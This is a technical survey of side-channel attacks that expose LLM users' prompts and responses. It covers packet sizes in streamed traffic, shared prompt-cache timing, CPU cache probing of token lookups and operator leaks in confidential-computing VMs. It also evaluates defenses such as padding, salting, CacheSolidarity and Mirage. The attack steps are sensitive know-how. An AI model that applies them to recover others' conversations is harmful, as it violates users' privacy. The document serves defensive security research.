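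The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had deployed fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while other providers declined or didn't reply. According to Microsoft, OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" that contains random text of varying length, Azure copied the idea, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". The scores in the table predate these changes.

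### Reconstructing whole conversations

NetEcho, an attack that Zhang, Wu and colleagues described in October 2025, is designed to recover both the user's prompt and the model's response. The researchers first surveyed existing defenses and sorted AI applications into seven types. One type consisted of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's own chatbots, which padded their messages and grouped tokens so that an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. The researchers attacked only the other six types, which included DeepSeek's chatbot, APIs that put a few tokens in each message, and chatbots that other companies had built on protected services.

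A chatbot built on another company's model can leak information through its encrypted traffic even if the model's supplier pads everything it sends. This padding covers only the connection between the supplier and the company that runs the chatbot. That company's software then unpacks the answer and streams it to its users one token at a time, often with a standard web framework that offers no padding.

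To compare the six types, the researchers used medical questionnaires and legal clauses to train a classifier to identify which of ten topics a conversation was about. Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy when it had only the number of tokens the model produced in each step, not the lengths of those tokens.

| Service | Tokens per message | Accuracy, medical / legal | Without token lengths |
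|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 1 | 98% / 93% | 73% / 55% |
| DeepSeek API | 1 to 3 | 94% / 89% | 73% / 54% |
| GPT-4o API | about 2 | 73% / 81% | 11% / 10% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | 1 | 92% / 89% | 11% / 11% |
| Chatbot built on Qwen3, padding upstream | 1 | 92% / 90% | 78% / 65% |
| Qwen3 API with speculative decoding | varies | 87% / 86% | 77% / 61% |

In the full attack, the attacker first sends thousands of questions to the same application and stores each conversation with its traffic. When the victim's traffic arrives, a retrieval model finds stored conversations with similar traffic. A language model on the attacker's own machine then generates a response in the style of those examples, using only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's traffic. A second model generates prompts that could have led to that response. The attacker sends these prompts to the application, checks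 whether the new traffic resembles the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues report recovering about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation. That figure is a similarity score, not the percentage of words recovered correctly. They compared the recovered and original texts by characters, shared words and meaning. Their headline results roughly match an equal average of these three measures across the six services. The same average, calculated from their published scores for the retrieved examples, measures how close those examples already were to the original texts before the language models wrote anything.

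| Text | Retrieved examples | Final reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical responses | 57% | 66% |
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Legal responses | 63% | 83% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |

The reconstruction of legal responses is impressive, reaching a character-level score of 94 per cent with the padded Qwen3 chatbot. For medical prompts, the later steps added almost nothing. These prompts followed a fixed questionnaire format, so any two would look alike, and the main results include no comparison with randomly chosen conversations. The reported 95 per cent success rate is also less striking than it sounds, because an attempt counted as a success if the average similarity of prompt and response reached 50 per cent, and the retrieved examples already averaged 69 per cent on the medical data and 52 per cent on the legal data.

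Retrieval depends on the traffic, so what it contributes is still leakage. But much of that contribution is finding the right topic and a typical conversation about it. If a patient's answers differ from the typical ones in only one symptom, a high similarity score doesn't show that the attacker got that symptom right.

The attacker must also know which application and model the victim uses, be able to query it, and have a local model that splits text into tokens in a similar way. In the main tests, the victims' conversations came from the same datasets as the attacker's practice questions. In a harder test with 100 legal topics and 80,000 practice questions, which cost $1,000, the attack still identified the topic 92 per cent of the time for a chatbot and 80 per cent for an API. The main attack cost about $55 in fees for 1,200 conversations, and the recovery took roughly 150 hours of computing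 on graphics processors.

### Agents and reasoning models

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling tools such as web search. Each tool adds its own pauses and bursts to the network traffic. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* that generating an image, for example, produces a short text description, a wait and then a large transfer.

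A neural network trained on packet counts and volumes in short time slices recognised five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1 per cent accuracy. Assuming that a person was using one of 50 known agents, it identified which one with 86.7 per cent accuracy. Results were somewhat worse when the traffic could also come from unfamiliar agents.

The agents somebody uses can reveal more about them than any one conversation. The researchers tried to infer which of 12 broad occupational groups each user belonged to. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, the right group was among the top three guesses 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The figure fell to 58.9 per cent for simulated users from all 923 occupations in the dataset. It was 69.1 per cent for 49 real participants, based on the agents they preferred to use.

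Encrypted traffic can also reveal what kind of task a team of agents is working on. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. Their classifier identified the kind of task with about 86 per cent accuracy, using only the traffic between the agents and the model. With a single agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5 or 78 per cent, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent when they trained the classifier on teams organised one way and tested it on teams organised the other way, so it had partly learned how the teams were organised.

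In the same study, an observer could identify with 95.7 per cent accuracy which of ten language models was answering. Two models built on the same base but trained differently were easy to tell apart. But the identifying patterns may come as much from the serving software as from the models. The size of the smallest burst of data hardly varied for any given model and took eight different values across the ten. Pouryousef and colleagues think fixed records in the stream could explain this. Even a field containing the model's name could have that effect. Rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent.

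These tests used small models on the researchers' own servers, and the observer always knew the possible answers and where each conversation began and ended. Under the same conditions, the researchers found that an observer could use response traffic to identify the category of a prompt, such as coding or summarising, 67 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by guessing.

How much a network observer can learn about an agent's browsing depends largely on where the browser runs. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) examines agents that browse the web from the user's computer. A network observer can see which sites such an agent visits, when, and how much data passes. GPT Researcher, for instance, splits a question into smaller ones and gathers evidence on each, so the sites it visits can reveal the question's outline. If the provider's servers do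 the browsing, an observer near the user sees only a connection to the provider.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Whisper Leak tested two early ones, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and the attack's scores on them were among the highest in the study. McDonald and Bar Or didn't separate reasoning traffic from answer traffic, so it isn't clear whether the reasoning made these models easier to attack.

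### Padding, batching and injection

To protect its traffic without giving up streaming, a service can pad its messages with random text, send tokens in batches, or inject fake messages among the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect. They measured padding on live Azure traffic and simulated the other two by altering recorded traffic.

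| Defense | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes in every message |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Delay before text appears |
| Injected fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Random padding hides the length of individual tokens better than the length of the whole answer. If a service adds a random 0 to 32 bytes to each of 400 tokens, the total padding averages 6,400 bytes with a standard deviation of about 190. An observer can subtract that average and typically estimate the length of an 1,800-character answer to within about 200 characters. The observer can also still see the number and timing of the messages.

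Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, despite an AUPRC of 92.9 per cent. The main Whisper Leak results may explain why. In those results, GPT-4o mini on Azure had an AUPRC of 93.4 per cent but a projected precision of only 1.5 per cent at 20 per cent recall. McDonald and Bar Or published no precision projections for padded traffic, but if it behaves similarly, someone searching a whole country's traffic for a rare topic would get mostly false alarms. False alarms would be less of a problem for an observer with a short list of suspects, who expects the topic to come up more often.

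NetEcho's results suggest that padding protects some services much better than others. If padding hid token lengths completely, the attack could use only the number of tokens sent at each step, as in the last column of the earlier table. Topic recognition would fall to chance for GPT-4o but stay at 73 per cent for medical conversations with DeepSeek, because DeepSeek's bursts reveal how many predicted tokens the model accepted. Whisper Leak's classifiers also used the exact gaps between messages, which may be one reason they still worked on padded GPT-4o mini.

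Sending tokens in batches gives an observer fewer message sizes and times to analyse. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. But Qwen2.5 Plus was already sending more than four tokens per message, and the attack on it still had an AUPRC of 99.1 per cent, so a batch size that works for one service may not work for another. Batching also briefly delays the text. Pouryousef and colleagues measured typical gaps of 19 to 52 ms between response packets, so at one token per packet, the first token in a batch of five would wait about 76 to 208 ms for the other four. Larger batches make the text appear in jerks, which users dislike. Batching does save some bandwidth, because each message carries a fixed amount of extra data.

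Fake packets preserve the speed of streaming, but the defence needs many of them to work. NetEcho tested it by inserting copies of real packets at random points. With one fake for every five real packets, topic recognition fell by an average of only 2 per cent. With as many fakes as real packets, accuracy dropped to between 12 and 15 per cent for the DeepSeek API, but only to between 33 and 39 per cent for the chatbot built on GPT-4o. These figures are rough. In one case, accuracy rose from 69 to 94 per cent as the share of fakes rose from 1 to 5 per cent, probably because the classifier's training was unstable.

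Padding alone would do little to hide what a team of agents is working on. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every feature based on size, their classifier still identified the task 54 to 59 per cent of the time from the timing of the agents' activity.

Users can avoid most of the problem by turning streaming off where a service allows it. Microsoft also suggests using a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all of a person's traffic and sends it through another company's servers. This makes it harder for someone on the same wireless network to pick out the chatbot's messages, but the VPN operator can still see their sizes and times.

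### Evidence of use in the wild

None of these studies reports such an attack on real users. Microsoft warns that oppressive governments could search for people discussing protests or banned material, but gives no example. Since a passive observer leaves nothing in the provider's logs, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

The Whisper Leak tests and most of the NetEcho tests ran against live commercial services over the internet, with ordinary network delays and load from other customers. But the researchers used their own conversations, and the software was given the starting point of each one. A real eavesdropper would have to find the conversations among everything else a household or office sends, and would not know in advance how often anyone discusses the target topic.

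## What a shared prompt cache reveals to other customers

An active prober who shares a prompt cache with other customers can find out whether any of them recently sent a particular text by sending the same text and looking for signs of a cache hit. A hit shows that someone sent a prompt with the same opening and that the opening is still cached, but it doesn't identify the sender or reveal the rest of the prompt.

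That answer is most useful to someone who already has the text, such as the rival with a copy of the contract. Someone trying to recover an unknown text has to test many guesses.

### Recovering a prompt piece by piece

The cache matches prompts from the beginning, so a prober can confirm the start of a secret before guessing the next part. Suppose a medical service writes a patient's name and then their condition after a fixed introduction, with 500 possibilities for each. Guessing the name first and then the condition takes at most 1,000 attempts, while guessing both together could take 250,000.

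EarlyBird, a 2025 attack by Song, Pang and colleagues, recovers prompts token by token by measuring the time to first token. A language model proposes likely next tokens, which reduces the attack to about 113 requests per token, according to a comparison by Sun and Xiao. PromptPeek, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented the same year, uses the order of the replies. Operators can set some engines to serve the waiting request with the longest cached opening first. If an attacker sends guesses among filler requests, the engine then answers a correct guess before requests sent earlier. Under the more common arrival-order scheduling, the order of the replies does not reveal which guess is correct.

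In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran both kinds of attack on SGLang, an open-source engine like vLLM, using 500 invented medical consultations. EarlyBird identified one hidden token among 467 candidates 92 per cent of the time on a 14-billion-parameter model, but only 6 per cent on a 1.8-billion-parameter model, because a small model processes prompts so quickly that a cache hit saves little time. OptiLeak, a later attack that uses reply order, recovered 68 to 82 per cent of its target tokens across the three models tested.

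These tests favoured the attacker because the server handled one request at a time, used longest-match scheduling, and matched cached text token by token. vLLM reuses only whole blocks of 16 tokens, so guessing one more token correctly usually doesn't help the attacker.

A probe also tends to spoil later ones by putting its own text in the cache, as Gu and colleagues found in their audit. Yan and Zhang tested a prober who sent a guess, waited, and sent it again. The prober then did no better than chance at telling right guesses from wrong ones, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.975 when they artificially removed the effect of the prober's own copies. In practice, a prober gets about one clean reading of each guess until the cache drops that text, so the attack depends heavily on how much a single reading reveals.

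### How the saved time reaches other requests

All the attacks above rely on the timing or order of the reply to the probe itself. In November 2026 Sun and Xiao showed that an obvious defense, delaying that reply until it looks like a miss, isn't enough, because a hit also shortens the wait for every request queued behind the probe.

They argue that when a cache hit lets the engine skip *h* tokens of work, all the later work in the queue moves forward by *h* tokens. Each waiting request gets the full saving, not a share of it. A prober with other requests in the queue can therefore detect the hit from their timing, even if those requests contain only random text and the reply to the probe never arrives.

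Sun and Xiao measured the effect on vLLM running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia L40S processor. With nothing else running, a cache hit on 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier.

Much smaller cache hits can have a larger effect because the engine processes tokens in steps of limited size. If a few extra tokens push the end of a request into the next step, the reply has to wait for that step to finish. When the researchers sized their requests to fill the steps exactly, a hit on only 16 tokens made seven of the eight requests behind it finish about 160 ms earlier. In that test, the probe's own response time gave an advantage of 0.07, while the response times of the other requests gave 0.987.

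Other customers' traffic makes absolute delays hard to interpret, but the prober can count steps instead, because the engine releases first tokens at the same time for all requests that finish in the same step. Sun and Xiao tested this under load by replaying a public record of conversations from Microsoft's Azure service. In each trial, the victim sent the secret text once and the prober took one reading. On one machine at up to half its capacity (two to three requests per second from other customers), the advantage was 0.98 to 1.00 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens.

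Those figures come from the second and third runs of the experiment. A flaw in the first run's design reduced the advantage on 256-token texts to between 0.50 and 0.94. The researchers fixed the design before the second run and changed nothing for the third.

The result also held for a second traffic record of mostly short requests (0.98 to 1.00), for a mixture-of-experts model (0.95 to 1.00), and for SGLang at up to a quarter of vLLM's capacity with texts of 1,024 tokens or more (0.96 to 1.00). When the researchers put an encrypting gateway in front of vLLM and moved the prober to another machine, the advantage fell to between 0.88 and 0.98.

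In a more realistic test, a victim asked questions of a system that looks up passages in 48 Wikipedia articles and adds them to the prompt. The prober had to identify which of four passages the system had retrieved first. It was right 97 per cent of the time on an idle machine and 85 per cent at half capacity, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The passages were public, but the system chose them based on the victim's private question. In this test only, the prober also knew when the victim was asking.

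### Where the attack weakens

The method works reliably only if no other customer's request arrives during the short period around the probe. Sun and Xiao calculate that, on the L40S, the chance of a clear period falls below 80 per cent once other requests arrive faster than about ten per second. At three-quarters of capacity, the attacker's advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the engine had already dropped the victim's text from the cache to free memory. A provider that guaranteed to keep cached text for a set time would remove that obstacle for the attacker.

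The attack also depends on how a service routes requests among its instances (running copies of the model), each of which may have its own cache. A router that prefers instances with matching cached text sends the probe to the right one, but a router that ignores the caches may send it to any instance. The table gives the advantage for a text of 1,024 tokens.

| Instances and routing | At a quarter of capacity | At half capacity |
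|---|---|---|
| Two, router favours cached text | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four, router favours cached text | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Two, router ignores the cache, one probe | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four, router ignores the cache, one probe | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Four, router ignores the cache, one probe for each instance | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Routing requests without regard to which instance has a text cached is a poor defense, because it reduces the cache's benefit to honest customers by the same factor as it reduces the leak. With four instances, a customer who reuses a text once has a one-in-four chance of reaching the instance that holds the copy.

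Larger steps also protect short texts. On a processor where vLLM handles 8,192 tokens per step instead of 2,048, the advantage on 1,024-token texts was at most 0.45. Texts of 4,096 tokens or more remained readable.

Sun and Xiao didn't measure any commercial service in this study. Their *Isonomy* tests give some reason to doubt that the attack would work well on the biggest services. If adding prompts of 100,000 tokens has no measurable effect on other requests, skipping 1,000 tokens is unlikely to have one. The attack also tests only for known texts, and nobody has shown that it can rebuild an unknown prompt on a busy machine.

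### Five defenses

Salting is an option in vLLM, and the other defenses in the table come from research papers. An attacker can still send requests and time the replies under all of them. The defenses differ in which of the attacker's observations their designers considered.

| Defense | Observations its designers considered | Main cost | Still works if the prober watches other requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
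| Salting | Any, since other customers' text never produces a hit | No reuse between customers | Yes |
| Selective sharing (SafeKV) | Time to first token | Checks before sharing | Only for text it keeps private |
| CacheSolidarity | Which parts of a request hit the cache | Some lost reuse | No |
| Mirage | Timing of the probe's whole reply, and the order of related replies | Delays when it suspects probing | Probably not, but untested |
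| Random delay (KVGov) | Time to first token | Every reply is slower | No, unless the delays are very long |

Salting adds a value specific to each customer to the label of a prompt's first block, which changes every later label too, so two customers' copies of the same text never match. Since there are no cache hits between customers, none can speed up the requests waiting behind them. Sun and Xiao conclude that salting each account separately leaks nothing to other accounts, as long as the victim's own behaviour doesn't reveal the text.

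Salting slows responses more when customers have more text in common. Pennas and colleagues found that separate caches had almost no effect on performance when users repeated only their own prompts, but cut the hit rate to zero when users repeated only one another's. Yan and Zhang found that separation increased the median time to first token by about 45 per cent for their largest model on public prompts. When 64 customers sent prompts with the same opening to a nearly saturated machine, separation increased the time from 0.54 to 1.86 seconds. Real traffic probably lies between these extremes. Pennas and colleagues cite an estimate that 9 to 60 per cent of requests share an opening with the same user's other requests, and up to 30 per cent share one with a different user's.

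SafeKV is designed to keep most of that reuse by sharing only harmless text. It treats new text as private until the text passes a series of checks, first by simple pattern rules and then by language models. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV from its description because its code isn't public. In their version, the rules took about 8 ms and the small language model took 2.6 seconds, partly because it shared a processor with the main model. About 3 per cent of prompts contained secrets that the checks missed, such as "I pick up insulin weekly". Strangers get no cache hits on text that SafeKV keeps private, so that text is safe from both kinds of timing attack. Attackers can still read text that SafeKV clears, and the Wikipedia test shows that the use of a harmless text can itself be private.

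### CacheSolidarity

CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues released in March 2026, records which user created each cached block and doesn't analyse what the text means. When a second user hits a block, the system serves the hit but flags the block, and other users can then no longer reuse anything the owner wrote after it. Many people can therefore share a common template, but someone guessing at the private details that follow it is soon blocked. Across the models tested, the average time to first token stayed within 6 per cent of that of an unprotected cache.

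Its security theorem does not cover secrets in the first block of a prompt or guesses that are right the first time. Pennas and colleagues consider these cases rare. In four collections of real prompts, at most 1.35 per cent of prompts had a secret in the first block, and a language model guessed a hidden detail on its first attempt in 1.5 to 5 per cent.

Those percentages apply to a prober who has to guess the text. One who already has it gets it right on the first try. Sun and Xiao detected another customer's first hit with an advantage of about 0.98, using only the requests around the probe. The flags created a second leak, because a flag left by the victim's request changes how much of a later probe hits the cache. They detected this change with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

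CacheSolidarity can also switch itself off when hits and misses take similar times. It measures the overlap between the two sets of response times, which is 1 minus the total variation distance, and stops isolating text when the overlap exceeds a threshold. Pennas and colleagues suggest a threshold of 50 to 70 per cent for general use. Sun and Xiao got an advantage of at most 0.19 from the probe's own response time under load, which suggests an overlap of around 80 per cent. At that level CacheSolidarity would switch off, even though the surrounding requests still revealed the hit almost every time. Sun and Xiao kept the protection on throughout their tests because the public code lacks the component that switches it off.

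### Mirage and its proof

Mirage lets the engine reuse cached text at full speed and alters only the time at which the customer sees the reply. For each sensitive opening, it counts how many different continuations a customer has tried. The first passes without delay, but a second soon afterwards triggers a lockdown, in which Mirage delays every reply under that opening to at least the 97th percentile of cache-miss times. It delays every token in a reply by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens don't reveal the delay. It also shuffles the order of replies under the same locked opening.

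Yan and Zhang report that Mirage cut the success rates of EarlyBird, OptiLeak and a third attack to 0.4 per cent or less. Ordinary public requests were at most 1.5 per cent slower than with no defense. A first request under a sensitive opening took 150 ms, compared with 418 ms for a request during an attack. On a busy server, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches.

The proof concerns how many probes a prober needs to recover a secret. Leaving out the terms that allow for occasional errors, the minimum is

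k ≥ N + (H − N) / δ

where *H* is the prober's uncertainty in bits, *N* is the number of probes that pass without delay, each assumed to reveal at most one bit, and δ limits the leak from each delayed probe. Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06. For a random token worth 17 bits, with one free probe, the formula gives 1 + 16/0.06, or about 268 probes. But if the prober is choosing between two equally likely texts, *H* is 1 and the formula gives a minimum of one probe. The proof therefore offers no protection against the simple question of whether a known text is in the cache. A provider can tell Mirage to delay the first probe as well, but then every sensitive request takes about 417 ms.

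Even with that setting, the proof covers only the timing of the reply to the probe, meaning the delay before its first token and the gaps between later ones. The engine still finishes early after a hit, which Yan and Zhang count as an advantage because the processor can move on to other work. That work may include other requests from the prober, which Mirage neither delays nor shuffles if they contain ordinary text.

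Sun and Xiao tested an idealised defense of this type, which makes the reply to the probe look exactly like a miss but leaves the engine's schedule unchanged. A prober could still detect the hit from the other requests, with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. They didn't test Mirage, which came out in the same month. Yan and Zhang also used longest-match scheduling, while Sun and Xiao's proof assumes requests are served in arrival order. That difference could change how a prober would detect the hit, but an engine that never idles while work is waiting must still spend the saved time on another request.

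The estimate of δ is also uncertain, because it comes from a classifier that examined 20 readings of each guess, and a better classifier might produce a higher one. For *R* independent readings, the proof limits the attacker's advantage to 1 − (1 − δ)^R, which is 0.71 for 20 readings at δ = 0.06. That limit would still allow a strong attack, so the evidence of protection against repeated probing comes from the experiments.

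Mirage's performance also depends on whether it counts probes across all users or separately for each user. In a stress test where innocent requests shared the same opening, a single count for all users caused it to delay 93 per cent of them. Separate counts removed those delays in a simulation, but they also let a prober make one more guess without a delay for each additional account. A prober could instead wait several minutes between guesses for the count to fall. Yan and Zhang expect other traffic to push the victim's text out of the cache before that succeeds, but this is less likely when a provider keeps cached text for up to 24 hours.

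### Random delay

KVGov, a 2026 proposal, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms to response times. That may hide a difference of similar size in a single reply. The requests behind a probe, however, can all shift by a whole step, and averaging several of them removes much of the noise. Suppose the prober compares *k* requests before the probe with *k* after it. If the added noise follows a bell curve and the engine's own noise is negligible, Sun and Xiao prove that

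advantage ≥ 2Φ(s√k / (2√2 σ)) − 1

where *s* is the shift, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a shift of 156 ms, noise of 20 ms and one request on each side, the advantage is at least 0.994.

To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle machine, the researchers had to add a random delay to every reply, averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds depending on the attack. The average delay was 9 to 16 times the shift it was meant to hide, so customers would lose far more time than the cache saves them. Sun and Xiao also prove that any benefit a customer can see from other customers' text carries information about that text, so the difficulty extends beyond random delay.

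### Accounts, resellers and the limits of isolation

Pennas and colleagues list how widely each of the main services now shares a cache.

| Service | Who shares a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation |
| Anthropic | One workspace (previously one organisation) |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | One account |
| Google Vertex AI | One cloud project |
| vLLM, run by its operator | Everyone, unless the operator adds salts |

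vLLM introduced its salting option after researchers reported the timing leak as a security vulnerability in 2025. An operator has to supply the salts, and every layer that stores cached text has to respect them. Sun and Xiao cite work on a shared storage layer that left the salt out of its labels, which let probers detect other customers' hits again.

Separating accounts doesn't protect customers who share one. Many customers reach a model through a reseller or relay, a company that forwards their requests to a provider and pays the bill. *KeyPooling* (2026), an earlier paper by Sun, Xiao and colleagues, traces the problem to the point where the relay replaces its customers' identities with its own. Suppose Alice and Bob use the same relay. The relay knows they are different people, but the provider sees one account and lets Bob's request reuse the text it stored for Alice.

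OpenRouter's default mode has the same effect. *CacheProbe* warns that both timing and the details returned with each reply may expose OpenRouter customers' prompts, so random delays alone wouldn't protect them.

Software agents make it easier for a prober to match another customer's cached prompt. Providers usually cache only long prompts, which for OpenAI means more than about 1,000 tokens, and few people would type the same 1,000 tokens by chance. But publicly available agent programs put the same long instructions and tool descriptions before each user's request, so a prober who runs the same program already has most of the text that opens another user's prompt.

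A relay is harder to check than a provider because it may send requests for one model through several upstream accounts. *KeyPooling* therefore treats isolation as a property of each route. Its test changes one part of the customer's identity at a time and keeps the prompt, schedule and model name the same. If the second request misses the cache, the caches may be separate, or the lookup may have failed for some other reason.

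The same weakness affects a company whose departments share an account, or an app that serves thousands of users through a single account. The provider can't separate these people because it doesn't know who they are. Sun and Xiao recommend that providers accept an isolation key from the company that does know, and use it as a salt. A relay could send a different key for each customer, and a hospital could send one for each department. Dividing users into smaller groups reduces cache reuse. Until such keys are available, *CacheProbe* advises organisations with sensitive data to connect to the provider directly or to supply their own provider credentials to the relay.

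## What processors and power draw reveal

An attacker with access to a machine can measure its hardware directly instead of relying on network traffic or the response times of a shared service. Some attacks require only running an ordinary program on the victim's computer, while others require controlling the whole machine or attaching a device to its memory.

### Programs on the same computer

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories that respond faster than main memory. These caches leak information because several programs share them and timing reveals what they hold. The prompt caches of language-model services are separate but leak in a similar way.

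In a technique called Flush+Reload, the attacker removes a piece of memory from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to read it again. A fast read means another program has used it since. This works only on memory that both programs share, such as the code of a common software library. Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later times how long it takes to read it back. A slow read means another program has pushed some of it out. The attacker learns which part of the cache the victim used, but not which address.

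Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, combined the two techniques to recover the answers of language models running on personal computers. A model produces each token as a number, and software looks up that number in a table to get the text. The lookup happens on the main processor even if the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The innermost cache has 64 sections, called sets, and on common processors the token's number determines which one the lookup uses:

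set = ⌊((token number × entry size) mod 4096) / 64⌋

If each table entry takes 32 bytes, for example, tokens 1,000 and 1,128 both use cache set 52. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about 2,000 tokens share each set.

The attacker's program runs on the same physical core as the victim's, since many processors run two threads on each core. It uses Flush+Reload on the library's code to detect when a lookup is about to happen. In a test with 1.2 million lookups, it detected 97.66 per cent of them with no false positives. The program then uses Prime+Probe on all 64 cache sets within a window of 15 microseconds on the desktop computer tested.

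A classifier correctly identified the token from a single measurement less than 1 per cent of the time, so the researchers sorted tokens with similar measurements into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn a sequence of groups into plausible text. The attacker learns the groups by sending their own prompts to the victim's model. Either about 250 requests to repeat chosen tokens or about 7,650 ordinary questions were enough.

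A language model acting as judge rated 56 to 87 per cent of the reconstructed general answers as equivalent in meaning to the originals, and 78 to 93 per cent of the medical ones. On a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, the general answers did better, at 76 to 87 per cent, compared with 61 to 76 per cent for the medical ones, so the success rate depends heavily on the measure used. The main tests used measurements from repeated runs of the lookup routine, which may be cleaner than those from a computer busy with other work. But the researchers also carried out a complete attack on OpenClaw, a popular agent program.

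The researchers tested a laptop and a desktop with consumer Intel processors, not servers. They suggest that the attacker's program could be a desktop application or a plug-in for a code editor. Malicious software running under the victim's own account could often read the chat history directly, so the attack matters most where several people share a workstation or the operating system restricts what a program can read. Running only one thread per core would stop the attack but can reduce performance by 25 to 35 per cent.

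An earlier attack, *I Know What You Said* (2025), targets the step that converts tokens into the model's internal numbers. It can reveal the prompt as well as the answer, although the prompt's tokens appear in scrambled order because the model processes them in parallel. The attack works only if the conversion step runs on the main processor. *I Know What You Said* calls this setup typical, while Weiss and colleagues count it among the special conditions that limit earlier attacks.

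Information can also leak between programs that share a GPU. The 2018 paper *Rendered Insecure* showed that one program could infer details of a neural network that another was running. NVIDIA (2018) rated the problem's severity 2.2 out of 10, which counts as low, and released a driver update in February 2019. A customer who rents a whole GPU may still share host memory with users of other GPUs in the same machine. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a leak through that memory.

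Some GPUs have also leaked data that an attacker could read without measuring timing. GPU programs keep temporary data in a small, fast area called local memory, and if nothing clears it when one program stops, the next can read what remains. Sorensen and Khlaaf's *LeftoverLocals* (2024) used this flaw to listen in on another user's conversation with a language model. The affected GPUs came from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Clearing local memory between programs removes the leak, so it is much easier to fix than a leak caused by sharing hardware.

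### What confidential computing promises

The operator of an ordinary machine does not need side channels, because the operator's software can read everything in memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how it could protect users' prompts and a company's model weights from the cloud provider that runs the hardware. It could also protect the prompts from the model's owner.

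The processor creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory even the operating system cannot read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX protects individual programs.

Customers also need to know that they are using a genuine TEE running the right software. In a process called attestation, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs a report containing it. A customer can check the report before sending a prompt, and a model's owner can withhold the key that decrypts the weights until the check succeeds. Both safeguards depend on the signing key staying secret.

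Some recent GPUs can join the protected area. NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data with the protected virtual machine through what NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, which holds encrypted data in transit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says the data is also encrypted in GPU memory, but in the general design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the GPU decrypts the data and stores it that way in its private memory, so isolation has to protect it there. The loss of performance is modest. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites 4 to 8 per cent for NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU.

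Encrypting memory hides its contents, but not necessarily how a program uses it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's system, found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not the information that organises the command queue. The main processor's caches and page tables can reveal much more.

### How an operator can read prompts anyway

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list side-channel protection as a feature of hardware isolation. But Intel's threat model for TDX explicitly excludes leaks through shared processor components and leaves them to developers. *TDXRay*, a paper by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, shows what an operator could learn through those leaks.

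Their attack targets tokenization, the step in which the main processor splits a prompt into tokens and looks up the number for each one. The lookup table stays in the same place until the program restarts, so the sequence of table entries that the program reads reveals the prompt. The operator follows that sequence in four steps:

1. The operator blocks access to the memory pages that hold the table, using a function that Intel provides for managing virtual machines.
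2. When the program tries to read a blocked page, the processor pauses it and tells the operator which page it wanted.
3. The operator unblocks that page, blocks another that the program always uses just after a lookup, and lets the program continue until it stops again.
4. The operator tests which of the first page's 64 cache lines the program has just used. The processor won't reveal their contents, but it reacts differently to an attempted read if the protected machine has the line in its cache.

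The operator first has to find the table. Llama 3.2's table contains 128,256 tokens spread over 2,175 pages. The researchers located all of them in about six hours by sending prompts that repeated chosen tokens and watching which pages the program used. After that, they needed to observe each prompt only once. They tested 500 short questions and 500 fictitious personal profiles on two small models.

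| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question, by characters | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles with all credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

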